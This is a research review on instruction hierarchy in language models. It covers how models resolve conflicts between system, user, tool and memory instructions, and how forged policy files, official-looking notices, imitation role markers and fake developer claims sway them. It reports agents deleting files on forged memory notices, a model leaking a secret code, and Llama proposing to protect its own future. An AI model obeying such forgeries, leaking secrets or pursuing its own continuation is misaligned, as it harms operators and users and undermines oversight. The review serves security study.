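On gpt-oss, the real developer role raised the policy's win rate by 19 to 26 points on the tasks about ordering steps and refusing actions. Those tasks also came with tools, so tools can't be the whole explanation. The role's effect seems to depend on what the policy is about.

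The experiment tested the fake and real policies in separate conversations, each against an ordinary line from a lower-ranked source, so it doesn't show that a fake policy overrides a real one. Both versions kept the heading, so the experiment also doesn't measure the effect of the label alone.

### First, last and after the task

The table gives the range of results within each model family. The first two rows compare a user's line with a saved note, so neither involves the system role.

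| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First line wins, both in one message (%) | 72.4 to 90.3 | 79.6 to 94.7 | 75.1 to 76.3 |
| First line wins, separate messages (%) | 25.0 to 48.5 | 23.0 to 62.7 | 53.2 to 53.4 |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line (%) | 6.1 to 17.4 | 11.7 to 41.5 | 62.9 to 75.7 |
| Gain from sending the operator's message last (points) | 19.8 to 48.2 | not possible | 12.5 to 20.4 |

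When two conflicting lines appear in a single message, models usually follow the first. Splitting the lines between two messages makes them follow the first one less often, by 20 to 61 points, and in 16 of the 26 settings they follow the later one more often than the first. A study that pastes both instructions into one prompt can therefore get the opposite result from one that sends identically worded instructions separately.

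Qwen 3 followed the system prompt less often than the prompt's early position alone would predict. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B followed an early line from the user, a tool or a note in about 16% of conflicts with a later line, but an early operator line in only 7%. A user who wants snake_case names from this model can usually get them by asking, even if the system prompt requires another style, so a forged policy would help little.

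The gpt-oss models show almost no preference between earlier and later messages, but they favour the operator's line. OpenAI's training is the obvious explanation, although gpt-oss and Qwen 3.5 also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them. The gap between the two families narrows when replies in which gpt-oss took no action are counted. The operator's line then prevailed in 51% of all usable replies from gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 30% for a Qwen 3.5 model of similar size. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell to 35%.

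The best evidence that the genuine role matters comes from tests that put the policy after the conflicting line. In that position, gpt-oss followed a developer message almost 88% of the time. It followed the same text only 54 to 63% of the time as a labelled user message, so the label could not replace the role. Qwen 3 followed the real system message much more often when it was moved to the end, but did so in a majority of cases in only 3 of 10 settings. The Qwen 3.5 template rejects system messages that don't come first. Operators might repeat a policy late in the conversation to benefit from this effect, but Laddha and colleagues warn that a preference for recent text also helps planted instructions.

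An instruction's position relative to the task also matters. Qwen 3 followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read an instruction after the task as a correction to it. This would help a forger who waits until the model has started work.

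Most of the instructions were single lines written by Claude, so they were much plainer than real system prompts. When the researchers embedded 50 of the tool and file-write scenarios in realistic text, the score for the operator's early line fell by another 15 to 30 points on gpt-oss. On Qwen, it rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Stronger wording and commercial models

WhoWins covers no closed commercial models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) includes some, but it tests placement without conflicting instructions. It puts an identical block of rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message, before an essay task. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku's compliance was 6.6 points higher when the rules were in the user's message, while Gemini Flash's was 8.7 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. So the system role isn't reliably the stronger place for an instruction,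 even without a conflict.

Tests of open conflict between the system prompt and the user give more favourable results. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, many of them commercial. All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. In one part of the benchmark, the system prompt sets a restriction, such as a forbidden word, and the user asks for something that would break it. The models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average, compared with 96.6% when the user's request was compatible with it. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Qwen3-235B 60.4%, though both models have since had successors.

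These figures seem to conflict with the 6 to 42% for the operator's line on Qwen in WhoWins. The mix of models is part of the reason, but the instructions also differ. "Never say this word" is plainly a restriction, whereas "Name every field in camelCase" could be a default that the user may change, and nothing in the WhoWins prompts rules out that reading. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should still keep camelCase, but a model from another developer may never have learned that rule.

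Firmer wording raised compliance even when the role and position stayed the same. In 99 scenarios, McCauley and colleagues added clauses to the system prompt telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. So some of a real system prompt's weight comes from its wording, which a forger can copy. The benchmark doesn't test whether those clauses would work equally well in a user's message.

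Models followed system prompts least often on tool use, as in WhoWins. They respected limits on permitted topics 97.1% of the time but a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. The cause may be different here, because a ban can stop a model from doing what the user asked, whereas the WhoWins policies only specify which of the equivalent tools to use.

A model that upholds the system prompt against users may still follow instructions planted in tool results. Grok 4.20 upheld the system prompt in 92.7% of conflicts with a user, but resisted instructions in tool results only 61.2% of the time, below the average of 69.6% across all models. The tool-result tests also involve some forgery, because some of the planted instructions come with formatting that imitates the end of the tool's data.

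### Early text reads as system text

Ye and colleagues used their role probes to look for the effect of position inside gpt-oss-20b. They removed the markers from 200 real conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, with its correct markers, at token 100.

The unmarked text at the start got system readings close to 100%, though none of it came from a system prompt. The readings then fell almost steadily. The genuine system prompt at token 100 averaged about 5%, much like the unmarked text just before it. Even a system prompt in its normal place lost its high reading within a short distance. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an older finding, that instructions in long system prompts lose priority, because the model may no longer represent the later parts as system text.

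Since the probes' training controlled for position, the association between early text and the system role must come from the model. This is unsurprising, because if the system prompt always comes first in training, a model can treat "first" and "system" as the same without doing any worse.

Still, the same model followed a late developer message in almost 88% of conflicts. The two results are about different roles. The probes had no category for the developer message, where operators write their instructions on gpt-oss, so a low system reading for a late "You are ChatGPT" is weak evidence of how the model reads a late operator policy. Ye and colleagues also caution that system prompt training varies a lot between models, and they ran this test on only one.

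If the result holds more widely, a forged system message typed by a user comes too late in the input for the model to treat it as system text. The model might still follow it as a new instruction, as two of the models Zhan and colleagues tested apparently did with forged messages in tool output.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the readings predict which side wins an ordinary conflict. They used 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave incompatible instructions, and compared the system reading with the user reading before gpt-oss-20b replied. Given a random case where the user won and a random case where the system won, a predictor based on the ratio of the two readings correctly identifies which is which 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length and 50% for chance. Misattribution may therefore explain some of the failures, but the predictor is too imprecise to rule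 out that in many cases the model correctly identifies the operator's instruction and follows the user anyway.

### Can a model know the source and still disobey?

In one WhoWins experiment, models don't need to work out where each instruction came from. The system message states that lower priority numbers take precedence, and each conflicting line carries a number. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed this rule in 95% of decided replies, yet it kept an early operator line in only 37% of that line's conflicts with later ones. The model can evidently apply a ranking when the ranks are written beside the instructions. It may not treat the system role as a rank, or it may lose track of the role, but this experiment doesn't show which.

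Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for an answer in the activations. They used 41 pairs of harmless instructions, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose, on eight models. To measure the effect of the system role, they compared

$$
\text{role effect} = \text{share following the system} - \text{share following the first line in one user message}
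$$

where the second term comes from putting the same two instructions in a single user message. The result ranged from +0.45 on Gemma-4-31B to −0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the models with clearly negative values "anti-hierarchy".

That name is too strong if these models behave like those in WhoWins. There, moving the second line to a separate message lowered the first line's result by at least 20 points, with no system role involved. A model that gave the system role no weight would then get a negative value on this measure, so the positive values for Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) probably understate what the role contributes. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check because its template pastes the system prompt into the user's message, which makes the two conditions nearly the same text. Its difference was only +0.02.

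Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a linear classifier could predict from the model's activations, before it had written anything, which side's instruction it would follow. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing and which side had which instruction.

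This is weaker evidence than it may appear that the model knows where each instruction came from. The classifier predicts which instruction the model will follow, not who wrote each line, and the researchers acknowledge that a model about to write prose must represent that choice somewhere. The 80% baseline also seems to treat the type of conflict and its direction as separate factors. If a model always prefers prose to JSON, it will follow the system prompt when the system prompt asks for prose and the user when the user does, and the baseline would miss this pattern. When the team repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, classifiers trained on one category of conflict did little or no better than chance on the others. They should have transferred better if they were detecting a general representation of which source has authority.

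The steering experiment is more informative. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of four conflicts, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average to Llama's activations while it wrote. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530, excluding garbled replies. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction exceeded 0.65, while two stayed near zero. Some successes were doubtful. At a somewhat lower strength, for example, the scoring program accepted a future-tense reply as present tense. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156.

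The prompts didn't change, so Llama must have been able to find the system's instruction and carry it out. In most of these conflicts, then, missing the instruction doesn't explain why Llama usually fails to follow it. But the system's instruction also came first every time, so the added direction may have made Llama follow whichever instruction came first, rather than whichever came from the operator. Steering the model with both instructions in one user message would test this, but the paper reports no such run. Zeng's earlier attempt, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), found strong internal signs of conflict between system and user instructions, but steering made the model follow instructions more closely whatever their role.

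### Where reasoning models go wrong

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to sort failures by the first stage that went wrong. Suppose the system prompt specifies camelCase, the user asks for snake_case, and the model writes snake_case. If its reasoning never mentions the camelCase rule, the model failed to identify an instruction. If it mentions both rules and decides to follow the user, it failed to resolve the conflict. If it decides to use camelCase but writes snake_case anyway, it failed to carry out its decision.

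Kariyappa and Suh count misattribution as a failure of resolution, together with missed conflicts and wrong rankings, so a high number in that category doesn't show that models misidentify the source. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what the model computed. The other two categories are still useful here because neither involves mistaking one speaker for another.

Kariyappa and Suh put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and a conflicting user message. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B at first failed mostly at resolving the conflict, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly left the system prompt's rule out of its reasoning. Gemma-4-31B shifted the same way, though it failed less often. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had mostly reached the right decision but then didn't follow it. In one example,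 a model the paper doesn't name noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, then agreed to describe its instructions as pseudocode and included the secret code in the description.

A smaller test shows that a model can recognize a conflict between instructions and still fail to obey the higher-priority one. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for the previous reply in French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. When the researchers instead asked the model whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every length. That question is a strong hint, because it identifies the message to suspect and suggests that something may outrank it. Even so, the correct answers show that the system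 prompt's rule was still available to the model when it ignored it.

Kariyappa and Suh used this question as a defence. A second run of the same model checks the conversation for a conflict, and if it finds one, the software adds a warning and restarts the reply. This greatly reduced failures on the format and wording rules. Some attacks still succeeded when an automated attacker kept revising its messages, but the check detected a conflict in almost all of them. In those cases the model already had a warning that the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, so better attribution alone would probably not have stopped the attack.

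## Does official wording carry authority without a forged marker?

Text can look official without forged role markers if it has a policy heading, a configuration file's layout or a job title. Suppose an operator requires camelCase field names, and a user pastes an official-looking notice that the standard is now snake_case. The model may accept the notice as true and, if asked, report that the standard has changed. It may follow the notice and write account_id instead of accountId. If the notice also describes the user as an administrator, the software around the model may let her open files she couldn't open before. Any of these can happen without the others, and most experiments measure only one.

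### Policy files

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer claimed that prompts written to look like policy files could bypass the safety training of models from all the major developers. If the format alone was responsible, the models were treating a prompt's layout as a source of authority. OpenAI's rules expressly deny such authority to blocks of structured text.

HiddenLayer's evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the policy format. *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), the company's own announcement, describes the technique as a combination of role-play and policy formatting. Role-play doesn't need a policy file to work. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* notes that narrative tricks had already got past safety training, and that HiddenLayer had to adjust its prompt slightly for some models. A controlled test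 would leave out the role-play and send the same request once as a policy file and once as plain prose. SecurityWeek describes no such comparison. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models need additional security tools, because it sells them. The models it tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, all have successors.

*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which keeps an assertion fixed and changes only the label in front of it, for example from "Instruction:" to "Example:". Changing these ordinary labels can change whether a model adopts the assertion, and the models tested include GPT-5.5. But a label is a much smaller cue than a whole document format, and adopting an assertion is closer to believing a policy than to obeying one.

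### Social rank against the system role

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Illusion* that framings based on authority, expertise or consensus influenced six models more than the system and user roles did. An authority framing might present one instruction as a chief executive's demand. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary text whom people defer to, and that these habits can outweigh later training on roles.

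However, social framings could beat the system and user roles without being especially powerful, because the roles themselves were weak. In *Control Illusion*, a system instruction to write at least ten sentences might conflict with a user instruction to write fewer than five. The models, all from 2024, followed the system instruction in only 7 to 47% of such conflicts. Position probably explains some of this, since the system instruction always came first and WhoWins later showed that models often favour the second of two messages.

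A plain statement of priority also had more effect than the system role. When the researchers labelled the two constraints and added a sentence to the user's message giving the first one precedence, the models followed the first constraint 52 to 81% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20% to 78%. The added sentence contained no forged marker, and any user could have typed it.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng tried to use social cues to strengthen the system role by steering along the difference between activations for consensus cues and for system-user conflicts. Steering along random directions raised compliance too, so the experiment doesn't show that models represent social standing and message roles in the same way.

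Models also defer to rank when it is part of their assigned situation. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a July 2026 study in which researchers paired models in roles such as manager and employee and had them hold conversations. Junior agents were more easily persuaded, and they complied more often when a superior asked for something unsafe. They weren't mistaken about who was speaking, since the researchers had assigned the ranks, but a forger who convinces a model that he is its superior could get the same deference.

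### Notes from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether wording alone changes models' answers. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note to the prompt that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the models changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected.

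In a test by Kumar and Chopra, official wording influenced models beyond the effect of the suggested answer itself. They kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and changed only the description of the source. All five open-weight models followed the answer least often when it was a hedged suggestion and most often when its source was described as verified, although the two descriptions in between didn't always fall in order. In a separate control, a factual note in a matching format changed at most 2.9% of answers.

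In most of the models, the verified source also had more influence than a user who claimed to be a domain expert. But the user was only "pretty sure" of the answer, while the source was certain. The models responded less strongly to hedged sources, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the hedge.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two kinds of deference inside the models. They measured the average change that the note made to the activations (the source component) and the average change that the user's claim made (the user component), then removed each while the model answered. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source component reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user component reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. Two other models showed the same pattern. Training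 a model not to defer to its users may therefore leave it just as likely to defer to a note with an official label.

The reverse experiment added an "authority" component to prompts that contained no note. OLMo-3.1 then switched to the wrong answer on 59% of the questions it had got right. Three other models switched on 16 to 33%, and Gemma-4 showed no reliable effect. These are the best results from a range of settings, so they are better evidence that the component can change answers than of how large the effect is.

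This kind of belief could make a forged policy more effective. The notice about snake_case is partly a factual claim that the operator has changed the standard. A model that believes it may use snake_case because it thinks the operator wants that, without treating the notice as an order. But a wrong trivia answer does the user little harm, and Kumar and Chopra's results don't show that the same label would lead an agent to take a damaging action.

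### A forged notice in saved memory

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured what agents did. In the main experiment, the agent managed files and had a saved memory of notes from outside the current conversation. One note imitated a routine institutional notice and ordered the agent to delete a project directory. Another told it to preserve the files. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion, so the conflict was between two notes in the same channel, one of which claimed more authority.

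Between June and August 2026, Leong tested this single notice on 46 endpoints, the addresses through which programs reach a model, and got measurements from 45. Each condition had at least 150 trials. The forgery counted as successful if the agent issued the delete command, which went to a simulated system. In the baseline, the memory contained the same deletion request without its official header.

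With the official header, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the command to delete the files in every trial. Without it, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. The header therefore accounts for all of GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate but only 38 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It raised the rate by 88 points for o4-mini and 77 for o3, so reasoning models were affected too. Later models tended to resist better than earlier ones from the same company.

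No Anthropic model in the sweep deleted anything in more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority. Leong also tried five increasingly strong claims on two models, and neither model deleted anything in any of the 300 trials.

Leong warns that these rates apply to one construction and don't measure a model's general vulnerability. For example, GPT-5.5 never obeyed the notice in the sweep, but in another experiment it obeyed a shorter record in a user turn in all 150 trials. That may partly be a sensible response to a user turn, since users are allowed to request deletions.

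Changing the wording had a large effect too. Leong wrote 50 other notices with different tones, lengths and claimed sources, and tried them on 29 endpoints. The average deletion rate was 1.2% counting only commands that named the protected directory or listed it among their targets, 12.9% when commands to delete a folder containing it were included, and 20.2% counting every deletion. Leong chose the strictest measure before collecting the data, but the second better reflects what the preservation note was meant to prevent, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. Unlike the original notice, the new ones didn't name the directory, so the agent had to choose what to delete.

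For o4-mini, the choice of notice mattered more than the operator's policy. The original notice's success rate fell from 96% to 40.5% when the system prompt forbade deletion instead of permitting it. New notices never succeeded under either policy. In another test, with 50 new notices and an explicit ban on deletion, 15 models issued the deletion command in 1.8% of trials overall, and 12 of them never issued it.

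Leong reached the hosted models through an institution's gateway and couldn't confirm which version had answered, so the model names are somewhat uncertain. The choice of endpoints also depended on availability, so the averages don't estimate how often such a forgery would work in real products.

### A permission or a reason?

The sweep compares a request with and without an official header, but a header can make a request seem more urgent, better informed or more legitimate, or several of these at once. Leong ran a smaller experiment that separates a claim of permission from an argument for the action.

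This time the system prompt gave the agent read-only access, and the user openly asked for a deletion. Only the saved note varied. When the note granted the agent temporarily higher permissions, it made the deletion in 53 of 150 trials. It never did so when a note of equal length explained why the deletion was justified, when a note forbade the deletion, or when there was no note.

A forged permission could therefore lift a restriction that an ordinary argument could not. The effect came almost entirely from GPT-4.1-mini, which obeyed in all 50 of its trials. GPT-5.1 did so in three and GPT-5.5 in none. An agent with no ban to overcome may act on any plausible request, so a forger may not always need official wording.

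### A test the model sets itself

A user can also claim authority without inventing a document. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 in an ordinary user message that the user had helped develop them. All five declined to accept the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked the models to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from anyone else.

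Claude refused because it had no records to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote some questions but said that good answers would prove knowledge, not identity. Qwen and Mistral asked about topics such as undisclosed datasets and internal evaluations. Abbas and Xu gave detailed answers based on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and both models gave the verdict "Verified". Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama accepted the claim less formally and proposed working with the user to protect its future.

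The procedure can't establish anyone's identity. The model chooses the questions but has no independent way to know the right answers, so it accepts answers that sound plausible. Someone with another language model and the public documentation can produce plausible answers. Harder questions wouldn't help, because even a correct answer doesn't show who gave it.

When asked whether their verdict had changed anything, Qwen and Mistral said the user had gained no new permissions, hidden mode or access to private systems. This is the models' own account of what they would do, and repeating requests they had previously refused would be a stronger test. Llama faced a test closer to that. It claimed to see its own hidden settings and infrastructure, and some of the details it gave didn't match the computer it was running on, but it still refused requests for server names and passwords for connecting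 to other services. Abbas and Xu don't give the number of runs, so their results show that these mistakes can happen, but not how often.

In an ordinary chat, the model usually has no permissions to grant, so a false belief about the user leads to nothing more than a friendlier reply. The belief becomes dangerous when other software relies on it. An agent might save a summary describing the user as a verified developer, and a later conversation might start with that summary as established fact. If a separate system checks permissions without using the model's judgment, the false belief is harmless.

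A summary can also create this problem by omitting the warning that nobody has verified a claim of authorisation. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies claims that lose this warning as one agent passes them to the next. Its controlled test removes only the warning, keeping the claim and the proposed action fixed, to measure the effect on a monitor that later judges the action.

### Does rejecting a blatant claim show that a model checks the source?

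Claude's record in the sweep could mean either that it knows saved memory has no authority to order deletions or that it has learned to distrust notices with official headers and urgent demands.

Another of Leong's experiments favours the second explanation. In October 2026, ten endpoints received a casual request in memory to delete the directory, from a colleague who claimed no special role and explained that it held old scratch files. All ten complied, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, had never obeyed a forged official notice in the same kind of memory message. If these two models had been following a rule that memory can't authorise deletions, they would have refused the colleague too.

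Obeying the colleague wasn't necessarily wrong, since nothing in the agent's instructions prohibited the deletion and removing scratch files is reasonable. The Claude models may have weighed each note's plausibility and likely harm, which is more sophisticated than reacting to suspicious phrases. Either way, the notes came through the same channel, so the models were responding to their content.

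Leong also asked the ten models to inspect their context before acting. The table shows how often they deleted files after a forged notice when they were not given this instruction, and how often they described a note as fabricated or unverifiable when they were. Two other language models judged the descriptions, and the counts include only cases where both agreed. Each figure is out of 150.

| Model | Deleted after forged notice | Doubted forged notice | Doubted neutral note |
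|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 150 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 150 | 54 |
| o3 | 21 | 150 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 139 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 150 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 150 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 150 | 101 |

GPT-5.4 obeyed every forged notice when it wasn't told to check, but doubted all of them when it was. The models' ability to question a notice is therefore a poor guide to whether they will do so unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doubted a harmless maintenance note as often as the forgery. The instruction to look for signs of fabrication may have made it suspicious of everything. Its doubt could also be defended as caution about the channel, since it can't verify anything in its memory, but it still acted on the colleague's request.

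The results depended heavily on the exact instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in only six trials with the wording used for the table. A longer version asked whether claims seemed authentic or fabricated and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. Given that version, the model expressed no doubt about any of the 150 notices and obeyed them all.

Leong has withdrawn the claim, made in the first version of the paper, that GPT-4.1-mini detected almost every forgery and obeyed anyway. The original scoring searched for words such as "fabricated", so it wrongly counted replies saying there was no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment, the model again obeyed all 150 times, but one judge found no reply that treated the claim as false and the other found only one. Across the ten models in the newer experiment, only 25 of the 509 deletions that followed an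 instruction to check came with a stated doubt. Models that voiced doubt mostly left the files alone, so for this kind of forgery belief and obedience largely go together.

Removing the suspicious wording often made the attack work again. Notices without the usual keywords succeeded 80 to 100% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 75% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A technique that Leong calls context blending succeeded 69% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These attacks were aimed at particular models, so the rates are not typical. Still, a model that reliably identified memory as a source without authority should have resisted them as well as it resisted the blatant claims.

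Leong found no clear sign of such a check in the models' activations either. Simple classifiers distinguished source formats almost perfectly on four open-weight models. In a stricter test on two models, they also separated two phrasings from the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", so they may be detecting only word choice. The test doesn't rule out that the models also represent the source in some other way.

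Recognising forgeries by their phrasing has a limit that no amount of skill can remove. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a text claims about its origin from the role of the message that contains it, and both of these from an origin that something outside the text has confirmed. The forger controls the claim completely. Suppose that genuine and forged notices are equally common and a model has only their wording to go by. Let $D$ be the largest gap between the share of genuine notices and the share of forged ones that fit any single description. By a standard result in statistics, the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve is

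$$
\frac{1-D}{2}
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of genuine notices cite a ticket number, 30% of forged ones do, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. Then $D$ is 0.6, and the best reader is wrong 20% of the time. If forgers cite ticket numbers as often as operators do, $D$ falls to zero and the reader can only guess.

One can test whether a model relies on more than wording by sending it the same official notice through the operator's channel and through a channel without authority. Edelman and colleagues ran a similar test with real and forged user requests. A model that checks the source should obey only the operator's copy, while one that has only learned to distrust official language will reject both, and so will ignore instructions from honest operators who write that way.

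## Does training teach models to check the source?

Developers teach the priority order by rewarding a model for replying correctly when instructions conflict. The model earns the reward whether it worked out who wrote each instruction or reached the same reply some other way.

In ordinary conversations, a message's position, role marker and style normally all indicate the same role, so a model that relies on the wrong cue makes no extra mistakes in training. Edelman and colleagues therefore class the acceptance of forged roles as a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation. The model has learned a rule that works on anything resembling its training data but fails when the cues disagree.

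Training on attacks might fix this, since a forgery makes the cues disagree. Whether it does depends on which cues the attacks separate.

### What models learned instead of roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether models trained on the priority order distinguish roles or just recognise attacks. The usual tests can't settle this because the hostile instruction is always in the user's message, in both training and evaluation. The researchers therefore varied where the instruction appears. In one example, a financial assistant's system prompt requires a fixed refusal when someone asks for specific investment advice, and the user asks for it. A sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints appears either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt.

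The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system prompt. A version fine-tuned on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' recipe refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two channels shrank from 26 points to less than one, so the fine-tuned model rejected the sentence almost regardless of who had sent it. A test that used only user messages would have missed this and made the model look safe.

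The test was small, with 50 prompts and ten replies to each, and the right reply in the second condition is debatable. The system prompt contradicts itself there, so OpenAI's preference for the later instruction favours complying, whereas Anthropic's preference for caution favours refusing. The training was supposed to make the model more responsive to the system role, but in the one condition where its behaviour had room to change, it became less responsive to the operator's final instruction.

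For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material for the system prompt's task or as a separate request. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to classify whether a text calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question without answering it. The researchers then tested the model on attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, in which players try to get past a model guarding a secret. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the model resisted.

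| Attacks | Before training | First training set | Swapped examples added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 |

The first training set seemed to work well against the Gandalf attacks. But the researchers read through the failures and found the model following a user's request to check some grammar, a task similar to those in the training system prompts. They then swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples, and the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, largely regardless of which role had set them. Adding swapped examples to the training data produced the improvement in the last column.

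The improved model had another shortcut. The researchers infer that it gave special status to the first few tokens and treated everything after them as equal, including the rest of the system prompt. Many real system prompts begin with general remarks, such as a reminder to be accurate, before they state the task. On one simple attack, adding the first few such remarks before the task cut the share of attacks resisted from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same remarks after the task did much less harm. To test whether distance from the start was responsible, the researchers replaced the remarks with meaningless filler, and then changed only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens. The model again gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction.

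This fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that gpt-oss-20b represents early text as system text regardless of its markers. Making the markers more distinctive didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues also trained the markers' input vectors on the first dataset, resistance to the two kinds of Tensor Trust attack changed by no more than two points. They argue that fixing one shortcut at a time only leads to the next. A larger model with more varied training might learn better rules than these small ones did, and the attacks weren't designed to imitate the system role. But the experiment shows that a model can resist most attacks in an unfamiliar set without learning to distinguish roles.

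Shortcuts can also hurt honest users. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models fine-tuned against prompt injection reject harmless text because it comes late in the prompt, contains a token common in attacks, or is about a topic missing from the training data.

### A toy model in three stages

Edelman and colleagues built a miniature version of the whole training process to see when such shortcuts arise. They trained a two-layer model on conversations made of meaningless tokens. Each role draws its tokens from its own distribution, so "style" means only that some tokens are more frequent in user messages and others in tool messages. The assistant has to draw from one distribution after a user message and another after a tool message, so its predictions show which role it has assigned to the preceding message.

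1. In pretraining, 90% of conversations have no markers at all. The rest have markers made of ordinary tokens, as chat logs on the web might.
2. In instruction tuning, every message has genuine reserved markers and wording that matches its role.
3. In adversarial training, half of the conversations contain user or tool messages with the other role's wording, and the model learns to respond according to the true role.

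The researchers then tested the model on user and tool messages that imitated each other.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery | Correct | Correct |
| Other role's wording | Fooled | Correct |
| Imitation marker | Correct | Fooled |
| Both | Fooled | Mostly fooled |

After the second stage, the model's attention went almost entirely to nearby content. After the third, it went to the latest role name at the start of a message, even when the marker before that name was fake, so adversarial training had replaced one weakness with another.

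The weighted sum from the same paper, $z = (1-w)c + wr$, helps explain the trade-off. Here $c$ scores the wording, $r$ scores the structural markers, $w$ is the weight on structure, and a positive $z$ means "user". Suppose a tool result has user-like wording ($c = 0.6$) and only its genuine marker ($r = -1$). The network attributes it correctly only if $w$ is above 0.375. If a tool result instead has typical tool wording ($c = -0.6$) and an imitation user marker that the network accepts ($r = 1$), correct attribution requires $w$ below 0.375.

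No single weight handles both cases. The network has to reject the imitation marker, which would turn $r$ back to −1, but it doesn't learn to do this in the last two stages because none of those conversations contains an imitation marker. Pretraining even gave the model a reason to trust such markers, since they reliably identified the speaker in the pretraining data.

The toy model leaves out nearly everything that makes language difficult, and Edelman and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training must follow this path. So they looked for the same pattern in a real model.

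### Two repairs that did not transfer

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed completely on both kinds of forgery in the "Who Said What" task. They trained one version on tool results with misleading wording and the other on tool results with imitation markers, then tested both on forgeries that neither had seen in training. The table gives the percentage of questions about a text's source that each version answered correctly.

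| Test | Original | Trained on wording | Trained on markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No forgery | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading wording | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
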